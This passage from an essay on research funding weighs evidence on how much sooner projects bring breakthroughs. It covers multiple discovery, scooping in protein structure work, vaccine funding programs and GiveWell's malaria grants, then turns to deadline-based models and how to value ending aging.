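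Both models leave out benefits that the winner can't collect, which often lead to too little research rather than too much. If the winner in the example could keep only a third of the $100 million, two teams would enter, which is the best number. If it could keep only a tenth, no team would enter. An additional team is therefore more likely to be worth funding, and less likely to add to a wasteful race, when most of the breakthrough's value goes to people other than the winner.

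### A year without innovation

Counting duplication, failures and reactions for every project in an economy would be very difficult. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid the problem by asking what would happen if a whole country stopped innovating for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. The country would reach every later level of productivity a year late, so its income would be lower by a year's growth in every year from then on. It would save money by paying for innovation a year later.

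If g is the annual growth rate of income per person, r the discount rate and s the share of national income spent on innovation, then:

Average benefit per dollar of innovation = (g/r) / s

For the United States, Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of national income. A permanent gain of 1.8% is worth 36% of a year's income, so each dollar of research brings an average benefit of $13.30. This spending includes failed and duplicated projects, and income growth excludes profits that firms take from each other.

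The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate, rising to $66.70 at 1% and falling to $9.50 at 7%. The calculation also assumes that formal research produces all the growth and that the benefits start immediately. An average delay of 20 years would reduce the $13.30 to $4.90. If new ideas are useful only once firms have built them into new machines and buildings, the cost of that investment lowers the estimate to between $4 and $5.30. Other corrections would raise it, since official statistics may understate growth by missing improvements in products, and income figures leave out most of the value of longer lives. Jones and Summers settle on about $5 as a conservative estimate and think that $10 or even $20 is possible.

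These are averages for all innovation, and a single extra project may do worse because other researchers could make some of the same discoveries without it. Jones and Summers therefore also estimate the return on additional research, using growth models in which extra work has diminishing returns, and get between $3.70 and $11.40 per dollar. In the lowest case, doubling research effort would raise its output by only 17%, but each advance would make later ones much easier.

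Davidson built his Open Philanthropy model on their method to compare research with giving cash to poor people. He starts with a simple example in which the world spends $2 trillion a year on research and productivity grows by 1% a year. An extra $20 billion raises research spending by 1% for one year, so incomes end up 0.01% higher than otherwise. He counts this gain for 8 billion people over 50 years. He also assumes that a given percentage rise in income is worth the same to everyone, rich or poor, and that a 1% gain for ten people is worth about as much as a 10% gain for one. On these assumptions, the $20 billion does as much good as raising the incomes of 400 million people by 10% for one year.

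Giving $50 each to 400 million people who live on $500 a year would also cost $20 billion and raise their incomes by 10%. Research and cash are therefore equally good in the simple example.

His fuller model values research at less than half of what his simpler model does. He credits research with only 40% of productivity growth, because new businesses, learning on the job and better use of resources also contribute, and he assumes that only 70% of the gain reaches the whole world. Investment in more and better equipment then multiplies the gain by about 1.5. He also allows for new ideas becoming harder to find. The extra research discovers some ideas that later researchers would have found anyway, so the percentage gain in income shrinks toward zero over time, and most of the benefit comes in the first hundred years.

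After the corrections, research is 45% as good as giving cash to people living on $500 a year. Open Philanthropy measures grants against giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000, which it calls 1X. On this scale, research scores 45X and the cash transfers score 100X. Open Philanthropy's tentative bar for funding global health and wellbeing work was 1000X. Davidson stresses that the research figure is for ordinary spending. The best projects could do far better, and so could policies that increase the amount of research cheaply, such as more visas for skilled workers. He leaves out possible harms from research, and considers this omission a very significant limitation. Like Cotton-Barratt, he assumes that extra research now doesn't change how much others do later.

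The two calculations differ most in how they treat time and income. Davidson discounts future welfare by 0.2% a year, so a 50-year delay would lower his result by only about 10%. Jones and Summers, like Cotton-Barratt in his fusion estimate, measure benefits in dollars, whoever receives them. On Open Philanthropy's scale, the $22 of benefit from a dollar of fusion research would count as 22X if it all went to people earning $50,000 a year, which is well below the cash transfers, and as 2200X if it all went to people living on $500 a year.

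## What evidence is there that projects have moved the date of a breakthrough?

Nobody can observe when a breakthrough would have come without the project that made it, so estimating how much sooner it came requires a substitute for that date. Evaluators may be able to use a rival's independent discovery, the progress of scientists whom a war kept from hearing about another group's work, or the progress of a similar technology that didn't receive the support being evaluated. If no such comparison exists, they have to ask people who know the field how long the wait would have been.

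### Discoveries made more than once

Oxygen is one of many discoveries with more than one discoverer. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Robert Merton, another sociologist, collected 264 cases in 1961. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone only a few hours before Elisha Gray, and Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880.

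The usual explanation for multiple discoveries is that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* dates this hypothesis to at least 1917. If it is right, most projects bring a discovery forward only slightly. According to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*, the discoveries in most of the 148 cases were made within the same decade, which would put the usual lead at less than ten years.

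The lists can't show how often this happens, because their compilers searched only for multiple discoveries. A discovery that nobody else was close to making had no second discoverer, so it couldn't be on a list.

The same selection makes the recorded gaps too short, because scientists normally stop working on a problem once they read that someone has solved it. A rival who is two months behind may finish before hearing the news, but one who is thirty years behind never makes the discovery, so nobody records the thirty-year gap. But some close rivals also give up when they hear the news, so a discovery credited to only one scientist may have had competitors too.

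More recent surveys start from important inventions instead of known multiples and still find a lot of duplication. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970. According to (Roughly) Daily (2025), he concludes that multiple invention was extremely common. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley cites surveys of hundreds of significant technologies, almost all of which had two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. The exceptions often began with an accident or a failed experiment.

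### Ordinary discoveries and important ones

The results change when researchers count all discoveries in a field, not just the famous ones. The economist Matt Clancy compiles several such counts in *How common is independent discovery?*

| What researchers counted | Share with an independent rival |
|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists | About 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999 to 2017 | 2.9% |
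| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007 to 2011 | 5.6% |
| US patents, from disputes over who invented first, 1998 to 2014 | 0.02% |

The first figure comes from the 1.2% of scientists who said someone had already beaten them on their current project. Clancy doubles that share because the average project was presumably half finished. He thinks the third figure is too high, because one author may have introduced the same term in two papers, and he considers 2% or 3% more plausible.

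He then uses these figures to estimate the wait for a second discoverer. If an idea has a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else will publish it, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will do so within twenty years. At a constant 2.5% a year, the average wait would be 40 years, so an ordinary paper would bring its result forward by decades, although the result might not be worth much.

Important ideas attract more researchers. In structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, the most popular group of similar proteins receives almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins whose structures two teams worked out independently collect 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. If rivals have a 10% chance each year of succeeding with an important idea, the chance that nobody else publishes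 it within twenty years falls to 12%, and the average wait for a rival to publish it falls to 10 years.

Clancy concludes that when people can see an idea's importance in advance, it probably has other potential discoverers, but most other ideas may not. His 10% figure is an illustration, and no study has measured it.

### Scientists beaten to publication

In structural biology, researchers can also measure much more directly how far behind the rivals are. Structural biologists upload each finished structure to the Protein Data Bank, an archive that keeps it confidential until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, searched the archive for races in which one team had already uploaded a structure when another team published the same or a very similar one. The losing team had finished its work without seeing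 the winner's result, so it would probably have published first if the winner had not existed.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races, involving about 5% of the 67,297 structures in their data. On average, the loser's structure became public a little over four months (0.36 years) after the winner's. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, released the structure of a protein complex in June 2013, and a team at Leiden University released theirs two months later. The Leiden team had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team did. Without the Irvine team, other researchers would have waited only two more months for the structure.

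Even this measurement isn't perfect. Hill and Stein dropped races that ended less than two weeks apart, which makes the average gap longer. They also had to rely on what the losers did after losing, when a team has less reason to hurry.

This second problem is much larger for teams that had collected their data but not yet uploaded a structure. These teams released their structures 2.13 years after the winners on average. But they also took about 1.4 years longer than the losers in the main sample to get from collecting their data to releasing a structure. Many seem to have used the extra time to add more structures or study what the protein does. If losing the race caused all of that extra time, they would otherwise have finished only about 0.7 years after the winner. If they were just slower teams, the winner's lead was closer to two years, and it could have been longer, because some of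 them used the winner's structure to help solve their own.

These less advanced rivals also outnumbered the others. Of the losing projects with the necessary dates, 1,778 were unfinished when the winner published and 979 had already been uploaded. Counting only teams that finish at nearly the same time therefore misses most of the known competition.

The short window also affects Clancy's calculation. He treats 2% to 3% as the risk over a year or more, but Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the wait between submission and publication. If that wait lasts four months and the risk is the same in every later four-month period, the average wait for a rival is about 11 years instead of 40, and the chance that nobody else would publish within twenty years is 16%. Neither calculation is reliable over decades, since both assume that new rivals keep appearing at the same rate.

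Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists to estimate their risk of losing such a race. The average answer was 27%, nine times the actual figure. Only 9% of those invited took part, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer. Still, an evaluator who asks researchers how close their rivals are may underestimate how much sooner a project would make a breakthrough arrive.

Competition can also change when the winner finishes. Teams working on the most contested proteins uploaded their results two months faster than teams working on less important ones, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. But Hill and Stein's related research suggests that teams in a race rush and produce lower-quality structures. If someone has to redo a structure before others can use it, the useful result may arrive no sooner.

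### Discoveries far ahead of their time

People also cite discoveries that nobody else seems to have been close to making. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and nobody else arrived at them until 1900. Other common examples are Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity and Barbara McClintock's finding in the 1940s that some genetic elements move within chromosomes. Most geneticists did not accept McClintock's finding until decades later.

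This evidence is weak. People who collect these examples choose striking cases from memory, so the examples can't show how common long leads are. They can seldom rule out that a rival was working on the same problem and gave up. When a rival did exist, it is often unclear whether the two worked independently. For example, the mathematician David Hilbert came close to general relativity while following Einstein's work, so we can't infer from his date how long the theory would have taken without Einstein.

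A lead is easiest to confirm when everyone ignores the discovery, which is also when the lead is worth the least. Mendel was 34 years ahead of the several botanists who rediscovered his laws in 1900, but hardly anyone used the laws in the meantime, so he may have brought their benefits forward by very little. The same may be true of McClintock's discovery.

Long leads are more plausible for discoveries whose importance nobody could see beforehand. Osamu Shimomura isolated green fluorescent protein in 1962 while studying how jellyfish produce light. Biologists later used it to make other proteins visible inside living cells. Few people had a reason to look for it in 1962, but several laboratories tried it as a marker once they needed one. If Shimomura hadn't found it, somebody might have searched jellyfish for a suitable protein at that point, or chosen a different marker, so even here the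 length of the lead is a guess.

Periods when scientists could not communicate provide a better test. If one side never hears about the other's discovery, its work shows roughly what would have happened without that discovery. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations to enemy papers fell by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides became less alike with each year of the war. If most discoveries were inevitable, the two sides might have kept working on much the same things. But titles show topics, not results, and the war itself gave each side different problems to work on.

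The Cold War separated scientists for much longer. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck for 20 years on a problem that no American he asked could help with, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a great deal of work on such problems. American mathematicians cited far more Soviet papers once the isolation ended, but the total number of mathematics papers and the citations they received did not change much. The most important results may have reached the other side anyway, or each side may have found them independently. Clancy suggests checking how many of the 100 most cited Soviet papers unknown in the West had a Western equivalent, which would distinguish these explanations better than anecdotes can.

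### A commitment to buy a vaccine

Economists can study what a large funding program achieves by comparing a technology that received special support with a similar one that did not. Evidence about rival scientists doesn't show this.

In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion toward pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries. The vaccine protects children against a major cause of pneumonia and meningitis. The pledge funded an advance market commitment, launched in 2009, under which manufacturers signed ten-year contracts to supply a set number of doses at no more than $3.50 each. Each manufacturer received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to the annual supply it promised. The money gave manufacturers a reason to build enough factories to supply countries that could not pay much.

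Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), who had all helped design the program, estimated in *Advance Market Commitments* how much sooner it got the vaccine to children. They compared the vaccine with the one against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poor countries, supported the rotavirus vaccine over a similar period without an advance market commitment.

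They considered five other vaccination programs from that time. Three used older vaccines. The fourth used the yellow fever vaccine, which many rich countries did not use, so its worldwide coverage was a poor benchmark. The fifth used the human papillomavirus vaccine, which is given to older children, who are harder to reach. Choosing rotavirus for the comparison doesn't seem to have favored the program, since coverage with other possible comparison vaccines was even lower.

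For the pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines, Kremer and colleagues divided coverage in the 73 countries eligible for Gavi's support by coverage worldwide. They counted years from each vaccine's global introduction, which they put at 2008 for pneumococcal and 2006 for rotavirus. On this measure, these poorer countries caught up with the world almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for rotavirus.

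They then multiplied the gap between the two vaccines in each year by worldwide pneumococcal coverage and by the number of infants in the 73 countries, and added up the yearly results. This sum is an area between two curves, like the one in the formula for expected gain. It comes to 67 million extra children immunized and more than 12 million disability-adjusted life years (DALYs, or lost years of healthy life) prevented.

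The figure of five years is only how much sooner the poorer countries finished catching up, and the gap was much smaller earlier on. In 2016 the program supplied enough vaccine for about 50 million children, so 67 million is only about 1.3 years' supply at that rate. Delaying the whole rollout by five years would eventually have meant about 250 million fewer immunizations.

The comparison can't show that the commitment caused even the smaller gain. The World Health Organization (WHO) didn't recommend rotavirus vaccine for all countries until 2009, three years after the start date used in the comparison. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine was already in use in rich countries before 2008, so health officials had more experience with it. There were also worse shortages of rotavirus vaccine. Kremer and colleagues take this as a sign that the commitment led pneumococcal vaccine manufacturers to expand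 faster, but rotavirus vaccine manufacturers may have had technical problems.

National decisions also affected the estimate. India, by far the most populous eligible country, did not introduce the pneumococcal vaccine until 2017, and then only in five states. If it had introduced the vaccine several years earlier for domestic reasons, the estimated effect of the same commitment would have been larger.

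Kremer and colleagues admit that they "lack a valid counterfactual" for the program as a whole. They argue that the program was still worthwhile if there was even a small chance that it sped up adoption, because the vaccine costs only about $83 per DALY averted. That is a reasonable argument for taking the risk, but it isn't evidence of how many years the program saved.

Their estimate is also more about delivery than invention. Vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were already in late-stage trials in 2007. The calculation treats the date they became available as fixed, so it would miss any benefit from faster development. It also provides little support for the original aim of such commitments, which was to encourage companies to invent vaccines that were still far off, such as one for malaria.

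### COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than 11 months later. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

Developers of Covid-19 vaccines saved time by running steps in parallel that they would normally take one after another. They overlapped the phases of their trials, and manufacturers made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Regulators reviewed data as it came in. The US government's Operation Warp Speed also backed several vaccines based on different technologies, much as the wartime bomb program had backed several ways of producing fissile material.

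The COVID-19 vaccine beat the mumps record by three years, but that gap doesn't show how much time any of these measures saved. Scientists had already studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which part of the virus to target, and companies had been developing the new technology for decades. Infections were also so common that trials could quickly collect enough cases to show whether a vaccine worked. A fast program under these conditions might have beaten the mumps record even without Operation Warp Speed.

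The answer is very different for individual vaccines. The US government paid for much of the development of Moderna's vaccine. Pfizer declined such funding, although it had a large advance order from the US, and its partner BioNTech received money from the German government. The US authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and Moderna's on 18 December. Without Pfizer's vaccine, the first US authorization would have come about a week later, and without Moderna's, the date would have been the same. But losing either vaccine would have left far fewer doses in the following months, so the date of the first success is a poor measure of what a pandemic vaccine project contributes.

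Estimates of the value of getting vaccines a month earlier are very large. In April 2020 the International Monetary Fund forecast that the pandemic would cost the world economy about $9 trillion over two years, or $375 billion a month. Having vaccines a month earlier would have saved less than that, because vaccination takes time and some losses would have continued anyway. Modelers at Imperial College London later estimated that the vaccines prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year, an average of 1.65 million a month. A month's delay in the rollout could have led to more or fewer deaths than that, depending on how many people had been vaccinated when each wave of infections arrived.

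At $375 billion a month, one day is worth about $12 billion, so a program costing that much could pay for itself by saving a day or two. This makes the spending easier to justify beforehand, but these figures can support a claim about a particular program only if there is separate evidence that it saved time.

### When funders have to ask

Most grants have no comparison as close as the one between two vaccines. GiveWell, which looks for cost-effective charities, faced this problem when it recommended a grant of about $5 million to the health nonprofit PATH in January 2022. The grant, funded by Open Philanthropy, was meant to speed up the use of RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, in parts of Ghana, Kenya and Malawi.

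These areas had served as the comparison group while the three governments tested the vaccine elsewhere in their countries. The vaccine's manufacturer, GSK, had donated doses, but somebody still had to train health workers, deliver supplies and inform parents. GiveWell estimated that the grant would allow vaccination to start about one year earlier. It also estimated that a full course of four doses reduces malaria cases by about 31% a year for four years, after adjusting for incomplete coverage and the limits of the trials.

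Starting a year earlier gives one more year's worth of children the vaccine. By GiveWell's figures, the vaccine prevents about 1.2 cases over the four years in a child who would otherwise get malaria once a year. If the governments would have started only six months later without the grant, rather than a year later, the benefit would be half as large.

The one-year figure came mainly from people involved in the work. According to GiveWell (2023), PATH believed it could help the three health ministries start at the end of 2022. GiveWell also spoke to the WHO, Gavi and officials at the ministries. PATH and the WHO said no other suitable funder was available, but GiveWell did not verify this independently. Most of these organizations wanted the vaccine to reach more children, which gave them a reason to stress how long it would take without the grant.

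More than three years later, GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reported a conversation with Scott Gordon, who runs Gavi's malaria vaccine program. He thought that without the grant, the areas would have introduced the vaccine in January 2024 at the earliest, and called this a conservative estimate. That is about a year after the planned start, so GiveWell took it as support for its original assumption.

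This is a useful check, but it is still an expert's opinion about a date that nobody observed. Some outside evidence comes from Cameroon, which in January 2024 became the first country outside the pilot to begin routine malaria vaccination. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi might have been quicker because they already had experience with the vaccine, or they might have been held up by the same shortage of doses. Cameroon's date therefore makes an advance of about a year believable but doesn't establish it.

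Comparing places with and without help is harder when each place receives only a little. In March 2024 GiveWell made another grant to PATH to assist with malaria vaccination. GiveWell's *PATH — Technical Assistance to Support Malaria Vaccines Rollout* (2024) warns that the expected effect is small enough to be difficult to measure, even with accurate and comparable data. A grant with such a small effect can be worthwhile if it is cheap enough, but the funder may never find out whether it saved any time.

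It is also often unclear whether the work funded by a research grant would have happened at all without it. GiveWell helped pay for a trial that combines malaria vaccination with preventive drugs, partly because it thought the trial would otherwise happen later or not at all. Suppose the results would be useful for ten years, until better methods replace them. If another funder would certainly have paid for the same trial two years later, the grant adds two years of use. If there was an even chance that the trial would have happened two years later or never, the grant adds six years on average.

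## What if the breakthrough is needed by a certain date?

Some breakthroughs have a deadline, a date or event after which they lose most of their value. If astronomers find an asteroid that will hit Earth in 30 years, a way to deflect it is worth an enormous amount in year 29 and nothing in year 31. A malaria vaccine has no such deadline, because one that arrives a year late still protects children born afterwards.

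With a fixed deadline D, only the gap between the two arrival distributions at D matters:

Expected gain = the value of being in time × [F1(D) − F0(D)]

This formula doesn't include how much sooner the breakthrough arrives. A project that brings the deflection method forward by 19 years, from year 50 to year 31, saves no lives, but one that brings it forward by two months, from a month after the impact to a month before, saves everyone.

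The laboratory in the first example raised the chance of a breakthrough by 10 percentage points within 10 years, 15 points within 20 years and 10 points within 40 years. It is therefore worth most if the deadline is year 20. The archive made no difference for the first 40 years, so it is worth nothing for any of these deadlines.

A deadline can also settle disputes about discounting. Funders with different discount rates could disagree about the program that raised the chance of success between years 10 and 30 but lowered it between years 30 and 60. Whatever the discount rate, the program helps if the deadline is in year 20 and does harm if it is in year 40.

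### When a best guess misleads

People sometimes argue that a field will fall just short of a breakthrough by the deadline, and that one more project would make up the difference. Suppose other groups will do 1,000 researcher-years of work before the deadline, the best guess is that the breakthrough takes 1,050, and a new project would add 100. If that guess were exactly right, the field would certainly fail without the project and certainly succeed with it.

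Nobody knows the difficulty of an unsolved problem that precisely. The table uses the box model, in which each doubling of total effort is equally likely to bring success, and keeps 1,050 as the middle of the range.

| Difficulty in researcher-years | Chance of being in time without the project | With the project | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1,050 | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| 525 to 2,100 | 46.5% | 53.4% | 6.9 points |
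| 105 to 10,500 | 48.9% | 51.0% | 2.1 points |
| 10.5 to 105,000 | 49.5% | 50.5% | 1.0 point |

The gain is ln(1,100/1,000) divided by the natural log of the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom. If the range of possible difficulties spans a factor of 100, the single guess overstates the project's effect by a factor of almost fifty.

Cotton-Barratt points out that relying on a single guess can also make a project look useless. If the best guess were 2,000 researcher-years, the field would seem certain to miss the deadline even with the project. But with a range of 200 to 20,000 researcher-years, the project still adds 2.1 percentage points to the chance of meeting the deadline. If the deadline were something like an asteroid impact, that increase would easily justify the cost.

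### When nobody knows the deadline

Often the deadline itself is uncertain. A safeguard may have to be ready before some other technology arrives, for example, and nobody knows when that will be. Cotton-Barratt suggests that this uncertainty smooths things out again, so that an earlier solution brings something like a stream of expected benefits. If g(t) is the probability that the deadline falls in year t, then:

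Expected gain = the value of being in time × the sum over all future years t of g(t) × [F1(t) − F0(t)]

This is the earlier formula for expected gain, except that the annual benefit is now the value of having the breakthrough in time multiplied by the chance that the deadline falls in a given year.

Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 40 years, and the breakthrough is equally likely to come at any time in the next 80, independently of the deadline. The deadline comes after 20 years on average, so the chance of having the breakthrough in time is 20/80, or 25%. A project that brings the breakthrough forward by one year changes the outcome if the breakthrough would otherwise have come within a year after the deadline. The chance of that is 1/80 wherever the deadline falls, so the project adds 1.25 percentage points to the chance of having the breakthrough in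 time. A project that brings it forward by five years adds 6.25 percentage points.

A known deadline in year 20 would give the same 1.25 points, because the breakthrough's date is uncertain and a one-year advance could still move it from just after the deadline to just before. Uncertainty about the deadline matters more when people can predict the breakthrough well. If the breakthrough would otherwise certainly come in year 30, a one-year advance adds nothing when the deadline is known to be in year 20, but it adds 2.5 points when the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 40 years.

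These figures assume that the two dates are independent, but general scientific progress may make both come sooner. If the breakthrough always comes within ten years after the deadline, with every delay in that range equally likely, a one-year advance raises the chance of meeting the deadline by 10 percentage points. It adds nothing if the breakthrough is always at least twenty years late, however uncertain both dates are.

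### A deadline for each person

A medical breakthrough can help a patient only if it arrives before they die. *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* describes people who take many pills in the hope of living until better technology arrives, knowing that it may not come in their lifetimes.

Longevity escape velocity would let people keep postponing this deadline, because their remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Steele (2026) explains in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)* that each treatment only has to arrive in time to stop the next thing that would kill you. He imagines a child of the 1950s who is saved by the new polio vaccine, takes statins for high cholesterol in the 2000s and lives long enough to receive a new cancer treatment in the 2020s.

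These personal deadlines are spread across all dates. By Ascani's figures, bringing escape velocity forward by a year would let 36.5 million more people reach it and gain 1,000 QALYs each, for a total of 36.5 billion QALYs.

The 1,000 comes from his assumed 1 in 1,000 annual risk of death, roughly the rate for people in their twenties. The chance of surviving k more years is then 0.999^k, and adding this up over all future years gives an average of 999 more years, though half of the people would die within about 693.

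Lower death rates give longer lives. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) uses the death rate of 30-year-olds in Switzerland and gets a median of 1,759 years, which implies an average of about 2,540. *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* (Turchin, Milova and colleagues, 2018) uses the death rate of 10-year-old girls in the US and reports 5,925 years, although the rate it quotes implies an average of about 11,900.

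Ascani's figure is therefore cautious if medicine removes every effect of aging. Efimov and colleagues also consider the case where it removes all but one, the mutations that build up in the body's cells throughout life. The liver can replace lost cells and could keep working for thousands of years, but the brain and heart mostly can't replace theirs. They estimate that the median lifespan would then fall to between 146 and 194 years.

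Someone who would otherwise have died at 80 might then gain very roughly 65 to 115 years instead of 1,000. A one-year advance would be worth about 2.4 to 4.2 billion QALYs, around a tenth of Ascani's estimate. The model is simple, since it assumes an organ fails once it has lost a certain share of its cells. Believers in escape velocity could also argue that the extra decades would give researchers time to deal with the mutations, but Efimov and colleagues consider possible methods extremely far from clinical use.

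### Too slow for anyone alive

Ascani treats the chance of reaching escape velocity separately from its date. Researchers might eventually stop aging in every scenario, but take so long that nobody alive before then escapes it.

In his slow-research scenario, a new therapy arrives about every 30 years and adds five years of healthy life. After a few centuries people would stop aging, but until then each generation would live only a little longer than the last. In the severe-roadblock scenario, therapies may come quickly at first, but research then stalls for so long that the people who received them die before the next ones arrive.

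Ascani considers the slow scenario somewhat unlikely, because researchers are already working on many of the hallmarks of aging in parallel. Yet that scenario adds five years of life every 30 years, or about 0.17 years per year, which is almost exactly the historical pace when measured by life expectancy. In *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity*, Patricio and Baudisch (2026) find that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest figure each year has risen by an average of 0.18 years per year since 1836.

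A project that makes escape velocity more likely can be valuable even if it doesn't change the date in the cases where escape velocity would have happened anyway. To estimate this value, Ascani would list how fast the risk of death might fall, give each outcome a probability and a number of QALYs, and subtract the expected QALYs without the project from the expected QALYs with it.

| Outcome | QALYs gained per person | Probability without the project | Probability with the project |
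|---|---|---|---|
| No escape velocity | 0 | 60% | 59% |
| Risk of death falls moderately fast | 200 | 30% | 30.5% |
| Risk of death falls very fast | 1,000 | 10% | 10.5% |
| Expected QALYs per person | | 160 | 166 |

The project gains 6 QALYs per person. If it changed these odds for a billion people, it would gain 6 billion QALYs. Bringing escape velocity forward by about two months would gain as much if escape velocity were certain to arrive.

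Five of the 6 QALYs come from the best outcome. The gain would be 2 QALYs if the whole extra percentage point went to the middle outcome, and 10 if it all went to the best one. No available evidence could distinguish a 10% chance of the best outcome from a 10.5% chance, so the result depends almost entirely on judgment. Ascani expects this kind of gain to be small for most projects, except for neglected work that could remove a major roadblock or speed up the whole field, such as new scientific tools.

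### Moving the deadline instead

A project can also help people reach a breakthrough by keeping them alive longer. Turchin and colleagues assume that radical life extension will arrive in 2100, when the world has 10 billion people. They estimate that if metformin, a common diabetes drug, added three years to the average life, about 250 million more people would survive until then. The trials would cost $60 million, or 24 cents per life saved.

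In this model, moving everyone's deadline back by three years does as much good as moving the breakthrough forward by three years. But the 24-cent figure depends on nobody else proving that metformin works, or finding something better, before 2100. If another funder would have paid for the same trials ten years later, people at the end of the century would have been taking the drug for decades anyway, so funding the trials now would help hardly any more of them survive until 2100. Ascani once valued a metformin trial on similar grounds, but later concluded that he had overestimated the chance that no other research would provide the same benefit.

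The three years are also uncertain. *Translating Geroscience Into Clinical Practice*, a review of aging research, finds that no drug has been proven to extend healthy life in humans.

### What does a year of advance cost?

Hourglass Magazine's *Cost-Effectiveness of Aging Research* (2018) applies Cotton-Barratt's formula to a more modest goal, delaying age-related disease by ten years from the age of 50. A 60-year-old, for example, would then have the disease risk of a 50-year-old today. Worldwide, this would prevent 176.8 million DALYs a year.

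The cost per DALY depends on which research counts as work on aging. Counting only specialized aging research, which costs $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion a year, gives $42. Including all research on age-related diseases, which adds about $104 billion a year, raises the figure to $1,050. One reader objected to the narrow definition because a cure for aging would also need advances in cancer research, stem cells and genetic engineering. The essay's author replied that specialists in aging had discovered drugs that clear worn-out cells, and that most cancer treatments have no effect on aging.

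Both estimates are optimistic about the chance of success. Hourglass Magazine sets the formula's tractability term, p / ln(y/z), at 0.56 on average, while Cotton-Barratt's inputs for fusion gave 0.11. With 0.11, the two costs would be about $220 and $5,400 per DALY.

Hourglass Magazine is too generous in calling aging research competitive with malaria nets even on the wider definition. It estimates that nets cost $437.50 per DALY, less than half the $1,050 for aging research. Its own inputs for nets, $1,965 for about 8 DALYs, give an even lower cost of $246 per DALY.

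| | Ten-year delay of disease | Escape velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hourglass Magazine | Ascani |
| Benefit of arriving one year sooner | 176.8 million DALYs prevented | 36.5 billion QALYs gained |
| What the estimate counts | One year of better health for older people | The whole future lives of people who would have died that year |

A DALY prevented is worth about the same as a QALY gained, so Ascani's benefit is about 206 times as large. The difference comes from what happens after that year. If a treatment for arthritis arrives a year sooner, patients have one year with less pain, and then their health is much the same as it would have been. If escape velocity arrives a year sooner, 36.5 million people who would have died are still alive, and most of them stay alive for centuries. Cotton-Barratt's simple formula doesn't fit escape velocity because it assumes that the benefit in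 a given year doesn't depend on how long people have already had the solution.

Hourglass Magazine's estimate leaves out longer life, and its author calls it a large underestimate for that reason. Adding Ascani's benefit to the same calculation would lower the two costs to about 20 cents and $5 per QALY, but only if escape velocity were as likely as a ten-year delay of disease. If it were twenty times less likely, the costs would be about $4 and $100.

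Some estimates skip this step and assume the size of the advance. A comment on *Should Effective Altruists Fund Aging Research?* criticizes a paper for assuming that $5,500 could end aging one second sooner. At that rate, a year would cost about $173 billion. Under the 1/R(n) rule, this would be right for a field that was certain to succeed and was spending $173 billion a year when it did. The commenter roughly estimates current spending at $11 billion a year, which would make a second cost about $350 if success came at that level. The paper's assumption could therefore be too pessimistic, but it also leaves out the chance that the field never succeeds.

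### Is a thousand years worth a thousand times one year?

Measuring the benefit in QALYs treats each year of a long life as equally valuable, which many people would not do. Most people would probably prefer a certain life of 80 years to a gamble with a 90% chance of dying at 20 and a 10% chance of living to 10,000, even though the gamble gives an average lifespan of 1,018 years.

*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* reports a survey of 198 members of the British public. Asked to choose between a population of 2 million people living 100 years and one of 64 million living 75 years, 69% chose the smaller population, even though it would have only a twenty-fourth as many total years of life. The preference for longer lives began to reverse at about 150 years, and only 52% chose the population of 2 million when its members would live for 200 years.

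These people gave extra weight to longer lives only up to a point far short of 1,000 years, so they clearly weren't adding up life-years. But they were choosing between imaginary worlds, and might answer differently if asked whether to let existing people die.

Discounting has a more definite effect. At 3% a year, an average of 1,000 further years is worth about 32 present years and 40 certain years are worth about 23, so saving someone from aging would count only 1.4 times as much as saving someone with 40 years left to live. At Davidson's rate of 0.2%, the 1,000 years would still be worth about 333.

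The value also depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. On a person-affecting view, adding new people has no value in itself, so a person who dies of aging loses everything they would have enjoyed, and no new life makes up for it. On an impersonal view, new lives count too. If a newborn replaces each person who dies, one person who lives for 1,000 years replaces about a dozen people who live for 80, so preventing the death may gain little.

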